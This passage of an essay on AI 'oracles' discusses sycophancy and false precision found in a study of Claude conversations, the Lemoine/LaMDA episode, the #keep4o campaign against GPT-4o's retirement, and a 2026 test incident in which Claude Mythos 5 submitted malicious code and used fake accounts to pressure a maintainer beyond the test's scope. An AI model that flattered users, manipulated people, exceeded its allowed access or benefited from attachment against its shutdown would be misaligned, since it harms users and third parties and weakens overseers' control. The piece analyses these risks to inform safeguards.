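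These figures measure only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting something they had done. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, then said the messages didn't sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot and say so.

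The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential for one of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A programmer can usually test Claude's answer, unlike someone who asks whether to leave a partner.

False beliefs arose most often because Claude validated what users already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, which would be especially dangerous in an oracle. If the evidence shows only that antibiotics will run short in late winter, an answer of "February 14" would make the official more confident than the evidence justifies. Users often helped form these false beliefs by seeking confirmation and building on each reply, so Claude was rarely steering a passive listener.

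People also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate collection of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the concern that training models on user approval can reward the wrong behaviour. Such conversations became more common in that collection between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

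Anthropic researchers led the study of their own company's product, Claude, and used Claude to rate the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow how a person's dependence grew over months.

Asking an AI for guidance is often sensible, and an official who accepts a well-supported forecast gives up nothing important. But an official who asks "Imports or rationing?" without saying how to weigh cost against lives leaves the oracle to supply the values as well as the facts. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it. A project could watch its operators' conversations for similar signs.

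### People who took the system's side

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He took his concerns to managers, published an edited transcript, and said he had found LaMDA a lawyer at its request. Google rejected his claims, put him on leave, and later dismissed him.

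Lemoine's case resembles the AI-box game in some ways. He had privileged access to a system, exchanged messages with it, and then took its side against his employer, to his own detriment. He was only one of many people at Google with access to the model, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

Lemoine's exchange with LaMDA does not show that it was trying to recruit him. In the published transcript, Lemoine asked whether LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed. When Nitasha Tiku, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, which would also account for what it told him. A model trained to continue human conversations can produce a plea for recognition when the conversation leads there, whether or not it has any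 goal.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved far more people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. No single user could decide which models OpenAI offered, but a collective protest under the hashtag #keep4o led the company to bring GPT-4o back as an option within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The protest therefore helped keep the model available for about six more months.

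Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for practical tasks such as work. One person called it a partner in a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they do not show what most users thought. Wu studied 61,846 posts over eight months and found that people also questioned whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had treated its users reasonably. Many campaigners therefore wanted the model back for reasons that could apply to any product they depended on.

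All of this could have happened without GPT-4o wanting to survive. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, and people often defend something they enjoy using. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write a eulogy for itself. Even if the model mourned its own retirement in such a text, that would be weak evidence that it wanted to continue.

A model can still benefit from attachment that it never planned to create. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If companies repeatedly kept the models that people campaigned for, they would be selecting for models that inspire attachment. One temporary reprieve does not establish such a pattern, but it is a reason to give the decision to shut down an oracle to people who don't use it every day.

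### Pressure on a stranger during a test

LaMDA and GPT-4o affected these people through conversation. In July 2026, a model that could also act on the internet pressured someone who had never agreed to talk to it. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The institute reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

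Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten such runs out of 122 across several models.

The incident is weak evidence about whether answers alone are enough to manipulate anyone, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled some of its safeguards. An oracle could not have created the accounts. The incident does show that a current model may try to influence a person who stands between it and its goal. The testers had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data, not to pressure anyone. This gives some support to premise 1, that an AI prefers some states of the world to others, but the preference may have lasted no longer than the task.

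In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the test. It often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. Operators therefore cannot rely on a model to avoid a harmful action just because it can recognise the harm when asked.

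Other models reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration had connected a test to the internet. Sabin reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test.

In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions to the model described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the isolation wrongly. Even after Anthropic knew what to look for, its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A developer that relies on isolation therefore has to test the connections regularly, and should not treat a configuration file or a contractor's assurance as proof that they are closed.

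Restricting a system to answering questions can provide a second safeguard. If the ministry's machine had no software for sending requests over a network, an engineer who plugged in the wrong cable would do much less damage. But if the restriction is only a setting, someone can misconfigure that too.
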